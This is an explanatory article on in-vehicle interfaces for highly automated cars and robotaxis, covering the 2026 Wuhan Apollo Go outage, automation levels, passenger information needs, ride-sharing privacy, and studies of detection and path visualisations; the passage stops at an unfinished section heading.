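# Internal human-machine interfaces (iHMI) in highly automated vehicles: what they tell passengers and why they were developed

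## What an internal interface is and why automated cars needed one

An internal human-machine interface, or iHMI, consists of the displays, sounds, speech, lights, vibration, buttons and other controls through which a vehicle communicates with the people inside it. Ordinary cars have one too, which includes the speedometer and indicator stalk. In an automated vehicle, software does some or all of the driving, so the occupants also depend on the interface to find out what the vehicle is doing, what it will do next and whether they need to do anything.

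On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" without elaborating, AP (2026) reported. One rider's car stopped after turning a corner, and its screen showed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in five minutes. The fuller wording in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes an instruction to stay in the car with the seat belt on. After ten minutes without help, the rider pressed an overhead SOS button and reached an agent in under twenty seconds. The agent said the network had failed, and the rider got out through a door that opened normally.

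A passenger surnamed Lu was stuck for nearly two hours one evening when his robotaxi stopped on an elevated stretch of Wuhan's Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. He called the number on the rear-seat screen and filmed his calls cutting off automatically one after another, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. His app showed the trip as active the whole time, according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

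A taxi driver would routinely have answered most of the passengers' questions, such as why the car had stopped, whether it was safe to get out and who was coming. The Wuhan riders instead had a screen, a button and a phone line, and what they learned depended on whether these worked. By September, Apollo Go was running again in some outer districts of the city, but Baidu had still not published the cause.

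### Inside, outside, and two meanings of one abbreviation

Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, use "interface" broadly to include the controls, the feel of the pedals and steering wheel, and the car's motion, since a person who feels the car slow down learns something about the traffic ahead. By contrast, an external human-machine interface (eHMI) carries signals from an automated vehicle to pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, for instance through a light strip on the bodywork.

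"iHMI" can also stand for "infotainment HMI", which causes some confusion in the literature. *From HMI to HMIs* (Bengler, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2020) uses the abbreviation this way and sorts an automated vehicle's interfaces into five types. Besides the infotainment HMI, there is an automation HMI, which shows the state of the automated driving, and a vehicle HMI, which covers such things as tyre pressure and fuel. The external HMI addresses people outside, and the dynamic HMI is the vehicle's own movement, from which people infer what it is about to do. The music menu and the alarm that calls a driver back to the wheel are both part of the internal HMI, but only the music menu is part of the infotainment HMI.

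The "i" in iHMI can stand for "infotainment" or, more broadly, "internal". *An Overview of Interfaces for Automated Vehicles (inside/outside)* (Merat, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives both in its glossary. It uses Bengler's narrower sense when explaining the framework of five interface types, then the wider sense for its own review because few researchers had yet studied the five types separately. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (2023) lists the same five types but replaces "infotainment" with "information". *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) credits Bengler and colleagues, along with a later paper, with a split into internal and external interfaces. The wider sense is more useful for asking what an occupant can learn from a vehicle, because a rider in a stopped car does not care which subsystem a message came from.

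Some researchers doubt that internal and external interfaces should be separate. The absence of a driver also prompted interest in external signals. The European project CityMobil2 ran slow driverless shuttles, and pedestrians and cyclists in La Rochelle answered a questionnaire about what they wanted to know from such a vehicle. The most important item was whether it had detected them. Work on the two kinds of interface then went on largely in parallel. Verstegen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Internal and External Communication*, propose a "holistic" interface that communicates the vehicle's present and future state or actions to passengers and other road users as a whole. They point out that safety drivers and passengers already gesture or talk to other road users on the car's behalf, which suggests that people inside and outside often have different information. Their sketch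 puts cyan light strips along the bottom of the window trim, inside and out. The strips pulse in the direction the car is about to move, and faster before a harder acceleration. They had not tested the design on anyone.

Dong, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Holistic HMI Design for Automated Vehicles*, presented the idea of a joint interface to twelve researchers and practitioners at a workshop in Ingolstadt. Three groups of four each invented a scene with a person in the vehicle and a pedestrian nearby, both absorbed in something else. All three groups came up with signals that grow stronger when nobody reacts. On a snowy mountain road, for example, the occupant would get a subtle visual signal, then a sound, then a vibrating seat. The group that imagined a traffic jam in the rain considered louder sounds and blinking lights to make the two people notice each other, but decided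 these were unnecessary because the car was standing still and working properly. Invented scenes can show that a joint interface has conceivable uses, and Dong and colleagues claim little more than that.

Internal and external interfaces may also remain only partly integrated. Most experts, and a technical report from the standards body ISO, hold that an automated vehicle should show people outside what it intends to do, not instruct them. But several of the most important messages inside the car are instructions, such as to take the wheel or stay seated.

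### Fallback drivers and passengers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The occupant's role changes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road and remains the driver. At Level 3, conditional automation, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task in set conditions. The person may look away but, as the fallback driver, must resume driving on receiving a takeover request. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment when the person must be in control.

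At Level 4, high automation, the ADS also reaches a safe state without human help when it cannot continue, using a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a stop. An occupant with no driving duty is a passenger. A person elsewhere may still provide remote assistance by advising the ADS or approving a manoeuvre while the ADS continues driving, but the passenger takes no part in this either.

A car's automation level does not always determine whether the person inside is a driver or a passenger. Carsten and Martens count Level 4 among the levels at which a person might have to take over, and a private Level 4 car with a steering wheel could carry its owner as a passenger along the motorway but need a driver at the exit. Carsten and Martens also doubt that levels mean much to the people in the car. They call the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 "highly technical and highly tenuous", and ask how somebody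 who has stopped monitoring the road could know what to do when the car needs them to act. In their view, drivers would rather know whether the car can change lane, overtake or handle a roundabout, which they cannot learn from a level number.

The phrase "highly automated" is also ambiguous. In SAE terms, high automation is Level 4. In older German usage, "highly automated" (*hochautomatisiert*) describes a car that drives itself while a person stays available to resume, which is SAE's Level 3. BMW still used the phrase this way in a 2023 press release, cited by Verstegen and colleagues, that announced "Level 3 highly automated driving" for its 7 Series. In a simulator experiment that Carsten and others published in 2012, "high automation" meant adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and distance, combined with lane keeping. That is closer to Level 2. The literature on highly automated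 vehicles therefore includes studies of passengers who never drive and studies of drivers who have seconds to take over. This makes handover part of the subject, even though robotaxi passengers never experience it.

### What an occupant can misunderstand

Situation awareness means knowing enough about one's surroundings to act sensibly in them. Its three levels are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. For example, a fallback driver who looks up from a film when an alarm sounds may see brake lights and a row of cones, understand that her lane is closing, and anticipate that the van beside her will move into the same gap. If she has only noticed the cones, she can take the wheel promptly and still steer into the van. Merat and colleagues, drawing on simulator, test-track and road studies, link heavier involvement in other activities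 under automation to insufficient situation awareness, slower responses to takeover requests, and slower or failed responses to critical incidents.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A driver with calibrated trust lets lane keeping work on a straight motorway and takes over before a tight bend that it handles badly. A driver who overtrusts the system would leave it to steer through the bend, and one who undertrusts it would switch it off on the straight. Carsten and Martens note that trust in a very unreliable system can be perfectly calibrated but very low, which is of no use. They consider overtrust more dangerous than undertrust because a distrustful driver at least keeps looking at the road.

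Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which automation mode is active or who is responsible for driving. Carsten and Martens examined the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, which both showed a coloured steering-wheel symbol while the steering assistance worked and a grey one when it was on but not working properly. In some cars of that generation, automated steering could drop out without a sound. A driver watching the road, as a Level 2 driver must, would miss the change of symbol and might not notice that the car had stopped steering until it began to drift.

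Many of these errors stem from the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is built to work. A motorway system may reach the limit of its domain at an exit ramp, in heavy rain or where road works have covered the lane markings, but the road can look much the same as before to the person inside. Carsten and Martens want a Level 3 or 4 car to warn in advance when it will not be able to cope, with the reason and a countdown.

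Transparency is the extent to which an interface lets people see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. More transparency does not always help. By 2017, Tesla's dashboard showed the lanes and vehicles that the car had detected. Carsten and Martens judged this display better at building trust than at keeping a Level 2 driver ready to intervene. The driver would have to notice what was missing from the display, and would have to look away from the road to do so.

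### How the need arose

The argument for such interfaces predates automated cars. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in passages that Carsten and Martens quote at length. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Vigilance studies had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm with sound would have to do the monitoring, an early outline of the takeover request.

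Drivers behaved much as she would have expected. In the 2012 simulator experiment, participants could choose among several activities as the car drove. Those who had earlier used hands-off lane keeping together with adaptive cruise control watched video for 43% of their motorway time with both functions on, without any encouragement to do so. The figure may be lower on real roads, since a simulator carries no risk of injury. But Carsten and Martens also collect evidence from outside the simulator, including people who fell asleep on a test track after being told that the system might fail.

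Research projects of those years concentrated on the transfer of control between car and driver. The European HAVEit project ran a simulator study of several designs for transitions that the driver starts and developed prototype interfaces for its demonstrator vehicles. Its researchers published both pieces of work in 2011. In the United States, a government-funded project used prototype vehicles on a test track to study how to issue takeover requests at Levels 2 and 3 and how to bring a Level 2 driver's eyes back to the road. Carsten and Martens thought this work valuable but found "remarkably little systematic research" on what an interface for automated vehicles should do overall.

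On 7 May 2016 a Tesla crashed fatally at an intersection in Florida. Its driver-support system, Autopilot, was a Level 2 function that could not negotiate intersections safely. Carsten and Martens treat the crash as a case of over-reliance and suspect that the name "Autopilot" contributed to it. They also argue that geofencing, a software limit on where a function operates, would have been one way to prevent it. The interface is therefore only part of the solution, because a car that blocks a function where it does not work needs no message to explain the danger.

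Tesla later made the consequences of ignoring warnings harsher. In the updated Model S, a driver could keep hands off the wheel for about three minutes before a silent text message appeared. Beeps followed about 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds or so the car braked and blocked automated steering for the rest of the drive. The version in the crashed car lacked that final stage. Other makers chose very different timings for a nominally similar function. The first visual warning came after about 4 seconds in the BMW 7 Series, 12 in the Volvo V90 and 30 in the Mercedes E-Class. A driver used to one car who then rented another would have had little idea what the absence of a warning meant. Carsten and Martens concede that airline cockpits vary in a similar way, but pilots train on each type and motorists normally do not.

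All of this concerned people who could drive if necessary. Driverless shuttles like those CityMobil2 ran had no steering wheel or pedals, so an alarm telling passengers to take the wheel would have been pointless. Robotaxis put individual riders in the same situation, and their operators placed screens and help buttons within reach of the seat, as in the Wuhan cars. An interface for a fallback driver has to prepare that person to act, while one for a passenger has to replace some of the company and explanation that a driver used to provide.

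### Six goals, and how they pull against each other

Carsten and Martens drew up six goals for an in-car interface. Merat and colleagues later recommended these goals to their own project's designers as a framework to test.

1. The person should understand what the car can do and what state it is in, so as not to mistake one mode for another.
2. The person's trust should match the car's real ability.
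3. The person should pay as much attention as the automation requires, and step in when necessary.
4. The car should spring as few surprises as possible.
5. The person should be comfortable, with little uncertainty or stress.
6. The interface should be usable, which means that its intended users can reach their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction.

Some of the surprises that the fourth goal refers to are merely annoying, such as a car failing to pull away when the vehicle ahead does. Others are dangerous if the driver's attention is elsewhere, such as a car accelerating towards a curve on a motorway exit because it no longer detects a vehicle in front. An interface meant to improve comfort can also reduce it by keeping people looking at a low screen. Carsten and Martens cite an experiment in which 25% of participants had some discomfort from motion sickness after 15 minutes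 of looking at a head-down display, and 50% after 35 minutes. With a head-up display, which keeps the gaze near the forward view, the figures were 13% and 27%.

The goals conflict more sharply as the technology improves. In the model that Carsten and Martens propose, a more reliable car raises trust and comfort. It also lowers attention and situation awareness, lengthens response times, and makes surprises rarer but more severe. The model is a simplified picture of how these factors depend on one another, without numbers. It implies that human-factors problems will persist until Level 5, where the car drives everywhere and needs no one's attention, despite the common hope that good enough driving software will remove them sooner.

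The list's relevance to passengers is less clear, since the paper is mainly about drivers. The items on attention and intervention don't apply, but those on surprise, comfort, trust and usability do. Even so, Carsten and Martens advise against informing passengers of Level 4 public transport about its technical capabilities, except for demonstration. They say a passenger in a driverless vehicle needs information about the journey, costs, ride sharing and emergencies. Bus passengers, similarly, don't ask to see the driver's licence. The comparison with a bus holds while the trip goes normally, but when a bus stops where it shouldn't, the driver can explain why. On the Third Ring Road, passengers had a phone number on a screen instead.

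## Working out what each occupant needs to know

Carsten and Martens list only a few things that passengers in driverless vehicles need to know, because these passengers never have to pay attention or intervene and so have no use for a driver's instruments. Before choosing any screen or sound, a designer can apply the same reasoning to everyone in an automated vehicle in four steps.

1. List everyone who may sit in the vehicle and what each of them has to do there.
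2. Divide the journey into phases.
3. For each person and phase, write down the question that person would ask.
4. Keep a piece of information only if it answers one of those questions.

The analysis starts with each occupant's duties, because these determine what information they cannot do without. Even a robotaxi passenger has a few duties, such as fastening a seat belt and getting out at the end of the trip. The owner of a private Level 4 car who takes the wheel after the motorway exit is listed twice, once as a passenger and once as a driver, because each role requires different information.

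Occupants with the same duties can still need different information. Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024), in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate this with an invented mother and her 15-year-old son taking a robotaxi from the airport. It is raining, and the mother, who is tired and has never ridden in one, wants to know that the car can cope. Her son is learning to drive and wants to know why it is moving to the left lane. The spoken explanations that suit him give her a headache, so she presses a button to turn them into text. Kaufman and colleagues propose a framework in which information needs depend on the person, the goal, the driving situation and the car's abilities. They did not test it, and a designer who followed it closely would have to know a lot about each rider.

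Age and disability also affect what occupants need to know. For *An Autonomous Shuttle for Everyone*, Kuck, Wagner-Douglas and colleagues (2025) held six workshops on the information shuttle users need. Their 28 participants included twelve people with undisclosed disabilities and four retired people.

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had recently used Chinese robotaxis, and took 22 rides themselves. They divide a trip into hailing, pick-up, travelling and drop-off, and riders had different questions in each phase. While hailing, riders wanted to know how long it would take for a car to accept the request, which the app did not show. At pick-up they needed the exact stopping place, since a car might stop 50 metres past the pick-up point or leave when a passenger was a second or two late. On the road they asked why the car had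 stopped. At drop-off, one rider had to get out beside 200 metres of guardrail and walk along the road beside passing cars. He had picked the spot himself in an app that did not show the guardrail.

Dividing the trip into stages can also show that some information belongs at a different stage. Riders suggested teaching people what to do in an emergency while they wait for the car, when they have time to read.

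A fallback driver's journey has four phases: switching the system on, automated driving, approaching the edge of the operational design domain, and taking over. During automated driving, she mainly needs to know how much longer she can keep reading before she has to take over, which a passenger never needs to know.

### Strategic, tactical and control information

A scheme that the psychologist John Michon published in 1985 helps to sort the many questions occupants may have by dividing driving decisions into three levels. Strategic decisions concern the whole trip, such as the route or a change from one road to another. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres, such as overtaking or turning left. Control decisions are the constant small corrections of steering and speed. Arrival time is therefore strategic information, the next manoeuvre is tactical, and the car's position in its lane belongs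 to control.

Because an ADS may make decisions at all three levels, Carsten and Martens see an argument for informing the person about each. They resist concluding that a person wants to hear about everything, because that assumes someone who constantly supervises the car. At a minimum, they say, the interface should show a person who may have to drive whether the car can handle speed and steering in the present conditions, manoeuvre in the present surroundings, and change roads or route by itself. This tells the person what the car can do at each level without requiring a running account of what it is doing.

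Michon's scheme covers only driving decisions, not emergencies, the vehicle's condition or strangers sharing the vehicle. One of Deng and He's interviewees saw the words "sensor lost" on the display behind the steering wheel. She did not understand them and thought a more nervous person could have found them quite scary. She had wanted to know about the car's condition, and had complained that she could not see the battery charge or tyre pressure, but she could not tell from this message whether her trip would be affected.

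### How little a passenger needs

Carsten and Martens' short list of what passengers need to know covers only one of the three levels, the strategic one, along with costs, ride sharing and emergencies. They assume that the vehicle is properly designed and that its passenger may be absorbed in something else or asleep.

Researchers who favour transparency start from the fact that many people do not yet trust these vehicles. Hollander, Hartwich and Krems (2022), in *Looking at HMI Concepts for Highly Automated Vehicles*, want to reduce passengers' distrust and safety concerns by giving them driving-related information. Kaufman and colleagues go further, arguing that a person who cannot find out how the car will behave, or why, has to ride on "blind faith".

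Part of the disagreement is over what "need" means. Carsten and Martens write about what a passenger requires, whereas most of the studies below record what people want. For example, a passenger may want to know that the car has detected a cyclist, but can reach the airport without knowing it.

Whether passengers need the extra information depends on what it is for. A passenger who cannot act has no need of it if its only use is to help somebody act. But if it also makes people willing to get in and able to relax, a nervous passenger needs it even though she has no duties. Comfort is one of Carsten and Martens' six goals, but their short list of what passengers need to know does not fit that goal very well.

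### What people ask for

Beggiato, Hartwich and colleagues (2015) examined drivers' information needs at different levels of automation in *What would drivers like to know during automated driving?* Feierle, Danner and colleagues (2020) examined those needs on city streets, in a car that never needs its occupant to drive, in *Information Needs and Visual Attention during Urban, Highly Automated Driving*. They started from earlier findings that people at lower levels of automation still want to know, to some extent, what the car is doing.

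Forty people experienced seven urban scenes in a driving simulator, including a left turn at traffic lights, roadworks, a broken-down vehicle and the start of a 30 km/h zone. Half of them had another activity to do. The display showed the system status, navigation, current speed and speed limit. In at least six of the seven scenes, system status had the highest or joint-highest median rating of the four, and the speed limit had the lowest or joint-lowest. Participants also wanted the display to show the car's manoeuvres, the reasons for them, the car's surroundings and more navigation data. They wanted this tactical information even though they had no driving duty, which counts against the short list.

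People who had another activity spent 32% of the time looking through the windscreen, compared with 76% for those who did not. The activity had no significant effect on the information people said they needed, and Feierle and colleagues attribute the differences they saw to individual passengers. With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People in a simulator may also ask for more information than they would want on a daily commute.

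*Evaluating feedback requirements for trust calibration in automated vehicles* reports a first study in which participants asked for feedback on the vehicle's status and intentions. In a second, 56 people watched videos filmed from inside an automated vehicle and selected the things in the scene that the car should tell them about so that they could feel safe, rely on it and understand its behaviour. The feedback they wanted correlated with their trust. This suggests that the need for information does not come from occupants' duties alone, although asking people to select objects encourages them to select some.

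Deng and He's interviewees had ridden in robotaxis on real roads, so their answers deserve more weight, even though all 18 were between 19 and 29 and most had degrees. Most wanted explanations in unusual situations, such as an accident, hard braking or an unexplained breakdown. Others wanted the car to announce lane changes and acceleration too, much as a navigation system announces turns. Riders complained that the existing explanations were too general. One noticed that the car always used the same sentence about the traffic being "a bit complex".

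Giving occupants some information can also make them need more. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), a sighted participant said that spoken information about turns and detected pedestrians made the ride feel less safe. If a pedestrian appeared and no sound followed promptly, people might worry that the car had not detected the pedestrian.

The short list also relies on the passenger being able to look out of the window. Blind and visually impaired participants in the same study found the spoken information significantly less reasonable than sighted participants did, though the groups did not differ significantly on whether it was necessary or whether they would use it. One blind participant wanted much more of it, including the current pace and the percentage of the distance covered. Another suggested announcing major streets and squares. These requests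 are mostly for strategic information, so they fit Carsten and Martens' principle, but meeting them requires far more than an arrival time.

Blind and low-vision participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) wanted such information on request. One said that constant information caused stress and anxiety. Another compared getting information they could not act on to being mocked. The participants did want a say in strategic decisions.

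The evidence supports showing journey information all the time. Most riders also want a reason when the car does something they did not expect. Riders differ so much in whether they want commentary on ordinary driving that it is better to provide it only on request, by button or voice.

### Whether needs fall with experience

Deng and He's most frequent rider had taken more than 100 trips. At first he worried that the car might run out of power or lose its signal, but the worry faded as neither happened. He still wanted the car to explain sudden stops and to ask whether he would like another route. Riders with 10 to 30 trips also asked for explanations of hard braking and long stops. The interviewee Deng and He cite as wanting routine manoeuvres announced had taken only two or three rides. These are only a few riders, but their answers suggest that experience reduces the need for commentary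 on ordinary driving more than the need for explanations of unusual events.

Feierle and colleagues found no significant effect of experience on information needs or on where people looked. The 16 experienced participants gave current speed a median rating of 3.5, compared with 6 among the 24 inexperienced ones, but they rated system status higher, at 6 compared with 4. Because these differences go in opposite directions, they don't clearly show a general decline in need. The experienced group also rated its knowledge of the subject at 4.69 out of 5 on average, but knowing a lot about automated driving is different from having commuted by robotaxi for six months.

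Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, followed 74 people for three days in an online study of graphics that show what a car detects and plans. Ratings were similar across the groups on the first day. After that, people for whom software kept adjusting the graphics based on their ratings gave better scores on every measure, including trust, perceived safety and mental effort. This is evidence for letting people revise their settings after the first ride. Three days is too short to show whether a regular passenger would stop wanting the graphics.

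### A twelve-minute ride

The table applies the procedure to an invented robotaxi ride. The passenger is a sighted adult travelling alone by day who has used the service a few times.

| Minute | Passenger's question | Information | Show or omit, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, at the door | Is this my car? | A code that matches the phone, then the destination | Show. A mistake is easiest to correct before the car moves. |
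| 0, seated | What do I have to do? | Belt, start button, how to open the door and call for help | Show, in the same words everywhere. Deng and He found different emergency door instructions in a safety video and on the door. |
| 1, pulling away | When will I arrive? | Arrival time and route | Show until the end of the ride. |
| 3, red light | Why have we stopped? | The state of the traffic light | Omit, because the passenger can see it. Give a spoken answer on request. |
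| 4, steady traffic | Is the car keeping to its lane? | Lane position | Omit. The passenger can see and feel this, and cannot use a more exact figure. |
| 5, lane change | Where is it going? | The next turn, on the route map | Show without sound, for those who want to look. |
| 7, hard braking | What happened? | "Braked for a cyclist" | Show at once. A passenger looking at a phone saw nothing. |
| 8, roadworks | How long will this take? | The reason and a new arrival time | Show, because the old arrival time is now wrong. |
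| 9, minor sensor fault | Is the car all right? | The fault message | Omit if the trip can go on as planned. Otherwise explain what will change. |
| 10, near the destination | Where exactly will it stop? | The stopping point and the way on foot, with a chance to move it | Show while the passenger can still change it. |
| 12, stopped | Can I open the door? | Which side to use, traffic from behind, a reminder about belongings | Show and speak. A mistake could injure somebody. |

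Carsten and Martens and the transparency researchers would agree on most of these rows. They would disagree mainly about minutes 5 and 7. Riders' own requests are a good reason to explain the hard braking but a weaker reason to announce the lane change, so in the table the lane change appears on the map without a sound.

Hiding the fault at minute 9 from the passenger spares her a fright but may leave her trusting the car slightly more than she should.

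Other passengers would need different tables. Kaufman's nervous mother might want to see at minute 3 that the car has detected the vehicles around it, and a blind passenger might want street names.

### When strangers share the vehicle

Passengers sharing a ride have at least three more questions: who is getting in, how much later they will arrive, and what the other person can find out about them. Carsten and Martens put ride sharing on their short list but do not say which details it should include.

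Flohr, Schuß and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Passengers' Information Needs on Fellow Travelers*, compared two ways of telling shuttle passengers who is getting on or off. Twelve women and twelve men, aged 18 to 81, sat in a tent fitted out as a shuttle, with video of a city on three screens. Each took two rides by day and two by night. On one day ride and one night ride, the display gave a fellow passenger's name, age, destination and photograph. On the other two rides, it announced only that one passenger was getting on or off. The fellow passengers were represented only by the display and the announcements.

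Fifteen participants preferred having the personal details and eight preferred not having them. Participants rated rides with the details as less risky, but only by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of security concerns did not differ meaningfully. In the interviews, they said the details mattered at night but were unnecessary by day. They most often named the photograph as important, followed by gender, age, name and destination.

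People who disliked the details mostly gave privacy as the reason. A photograph of a fellow passenger can be reassuring, but one man worried that drunk passengers at night might see that "Anna", the invented young woman on the display, was about to get on and decide to bother her.

A little personal information about fellow passengers can be worse than none. *Generation Y's Information Needs Concerning Sharing Rides* (2021) describes an online experiment in which 154 people aged 18 to 39 stated the most they would pay to share a ride. The average was about 74% of the price of riding alone. A full profile with name, picture and rating raised the amount, while a name alone lowered it, especially a man's name. Whether the vehicle had a driver made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected people to want more information without one. Names and pictures also let people choose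 companions by sex or origin, and the paper cites an earlier study which found that German users of a ride-sharing service discriminated against Turkish men.

One participant in the shuttle experiment found it important at night that the other passengers were registered. An operator could check passengers' identities and tell riders it had done so without showing anyone's face or name, though Flohr and colleagues did not test this option. Their participants mentioned destinations least often, so destinations are the easiest detail to leave out. Omitting them also keeps strangers from learning in advance where someone will get off at night.

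## Showing what the car detects and plans to do

Riders who wanted more than an arrival time mostly asked what the car had detected and what it would do next. Carmakers usually show this as a simplified, animated drawing of the street, with the car in the middle, plain figures for the people and vehicles around it, and a coloured ribbon along its planned path. Tesla shows one to drivers on the car's display, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows one on its cabin screens. Software draws the whole scene from part of the data the car uses to drive, rather than simplifying a camera picture.

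### From sensor data to drawing

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) describe the usual steps from sensor data to driving, then test how much of this process to show passengers. Cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, while maps and satellite positioning locate the car on the road. Software finds the objects in the data and classifies each one, for example as a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. It then predicts what each object will do, chooses a manoeuvre based on those predictions, plans an exact path and turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

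*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) describes the later steps in a research car at Ulm University. The car used its sensors to estimate where each nearby vehicle was and how it was moving. A neural network trained on more than 300,000 recorded traffic situations forecast six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds, each with a probability. A planner then computed the car's own path, first roughly, using models of how people drive, and then precisely, for a comfortable ride within the limits of safety and physics.

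Viewers did not see most of this, because the researchers avoided clutter by drawing only the most likely path for each vehicle. If the network gave a van a 45% chance of going straight on and a 40% chance of turning right, the viewer would see only a line going straight on. The line also looks more exact than it is. On the benchmark that the network's developers used, its forecasts ended about four metres from the vehicle's true position, roughly the length of a car.

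In semantic segmentation, software assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class, such as road, sky or building. Researchers at Ulm who turned this into graphics showed only pedestrians and cyclists (red), vehicles (blue) and signs (yellow), because these affect where the car goes. They showed pedestrians' intentions instead of their paths, since the planning software mainly needs to know whether someone will cross. Designers have no standard to follow for these choices. Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) reviewed 157 papers on segmentation for automated cars in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*. Only 50 of the papers included an example image, and those did not share a colour scheme.

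The last step is to smooth the graphics. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), the software used to find pedestrians sometimes reported several impossible bodies for one person, which made the graphics flicker. The researchers deleted any detection box that overlapped another by 95%. A filter like this makes the picture steadier, but it also removes a sign that the software was detecting people unreliably.

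### Detected objects only

The simplest design marks only what the car has recognised. Colouring an object's pixels has an advantage over a neat symbol because the colour breaks up or disappears when the software loses a pedestrian, so the viewer can see that the detection is uncertain without reading a percentage. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt et al., 2025), which is about people assisting cars remotely, likewise suggests that coloured pixels may make detection more transparent than boxes do.

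Colley and colleagues first showed 32 people five versions of a 50-second simulated city ride. One had no graphics. The other four put the colouring either on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard or directly over the objects, as if on the windscreen, and marked either moving objects only or signs as well. The windscreen version with signs did best. People rated their situation awareness at 19.56 with it and 16.25 without graphics. Their trust ratings were also higher with it, but that difference just missed statistical significance. The simulation coloured every object perfectly, which no real system does.

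They therefore repeated the test with real footage. Forty-one people watched a three-and-a-half-minute ride through the centre of Ulm, once plain and once with colouring from a neural network, which flickered. Self-rated awareness rose from 16.61 to 21.02, while trust hardly changed. One participant wrote that the graphics "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and admitted to having trusted the plain version too much. On average, though, people thought the car recognised objects better when they could see the colouring, despite its mistakes.

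The gain in awareness needs some caution because participants rated themselves, and nobody checked whether they had noticed more pedestrians. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports two user studies that also looked at hazard perception. Scenes with only selected object types coloured commonly worked as well as a realistic view, and sometimes better. The intended users were remote operators, but the result favours marking a few kinds of object over colouring the whole street.

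### Predicted motion and the planned path

In Kaufman and colleagues' fictional story, the nervous mother relaxes when a display shows the vehicles her car has detected and where they and her car will go next. The car's announcement that it has never crashed does not reassure her. Two online experiments tested similar graphics on real people, with conflicting results.

In the 2022 experiment, 216 people in the United States watched a ride through a busy city centre. Each saw one of eight versions, which differed in whether they showed coloured objects, predictions and the planned path. Circles above pedestrians showed whether the software predicted they would cross, predicted they would stay or was uncertain. Arrows ahead of the vehicles shaded from blue where the prediction was certain to pink where it was not. The pedestrian predictions came from a neural network, but the researchers drew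 the arrows by hand in video-editing software.

In 2023 the Ulm group used real output from its research car. Each of 238 people watched one of four versions of a drive of nearly seven minutes through a calmer town, with lines shading from blue to red. The table shows these results beside those of the 2021 test with real footage. That test used a different trust questionnaire, so its trust scores are not comparable with the others.

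| Experiment | Graphics added | Self-rated situation awareness | Trust | Mental load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, 41 people | Coloured objects | Up, 16.61 to 21.02 | No change, 3.31 and 3.32 | No significant change |
| Colley and colleagues, 2022, 216 people | Coloured objects | No overall change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Same | Predictions | No overall change | No significant change | Up, 9.89 to 12.40 |
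| Same | Planned path | No overall change | Down, 3.54 to 3.11 | No significant change |
| Colley and colleagues, 2023, 238 people | Predictions | No overall change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Same | Planned path | No overall change | Up, 3.41 to 3.71 | No significant change |

Showing the planned path lowered trust in one experiment and raised it by a similar amount in the other, on the same five-point scale. The street, the symbols and the source of the arrows differed between the two, so the cause of the opposite results is unclear. Coloured objects raised overall awareness only in 2021, when each person saw both versions and could compare them. There is a modest case for drawing the path, because in 2023 it made people slightly surer what the car would do next (5.10 instead of 4.90 out of 7), which is useful even if trust doesn't change.

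The evidence for showing passengers predictions of other people's movements is weaker. In a 2022 study, the predictions raised ratings of clutter from 2.53 to 4.16 out of 7, and people who saw them thought the car was worse at recognising pedestrians. Colley and colleagues write in their 2023 abstract that predictions improved perceived safety, but the difference was not statistically significant in their tests.

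In the 2023 recording, a person drove the research car throughout so that its computers were free for recording, but participants believed that they were watching an automated ride. They rated its steering at 5.93 out of 7 with predictions on the screen and 5.51 without them, and its speed control at 5.67 with predictions and 5.24 without. The graphics raised these ratings even though the driving was identical in every version, which makes the ratings harder to take at face value. An operator could exploit this effect to get better ratings for the same driving.

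### Showing how sure the car is

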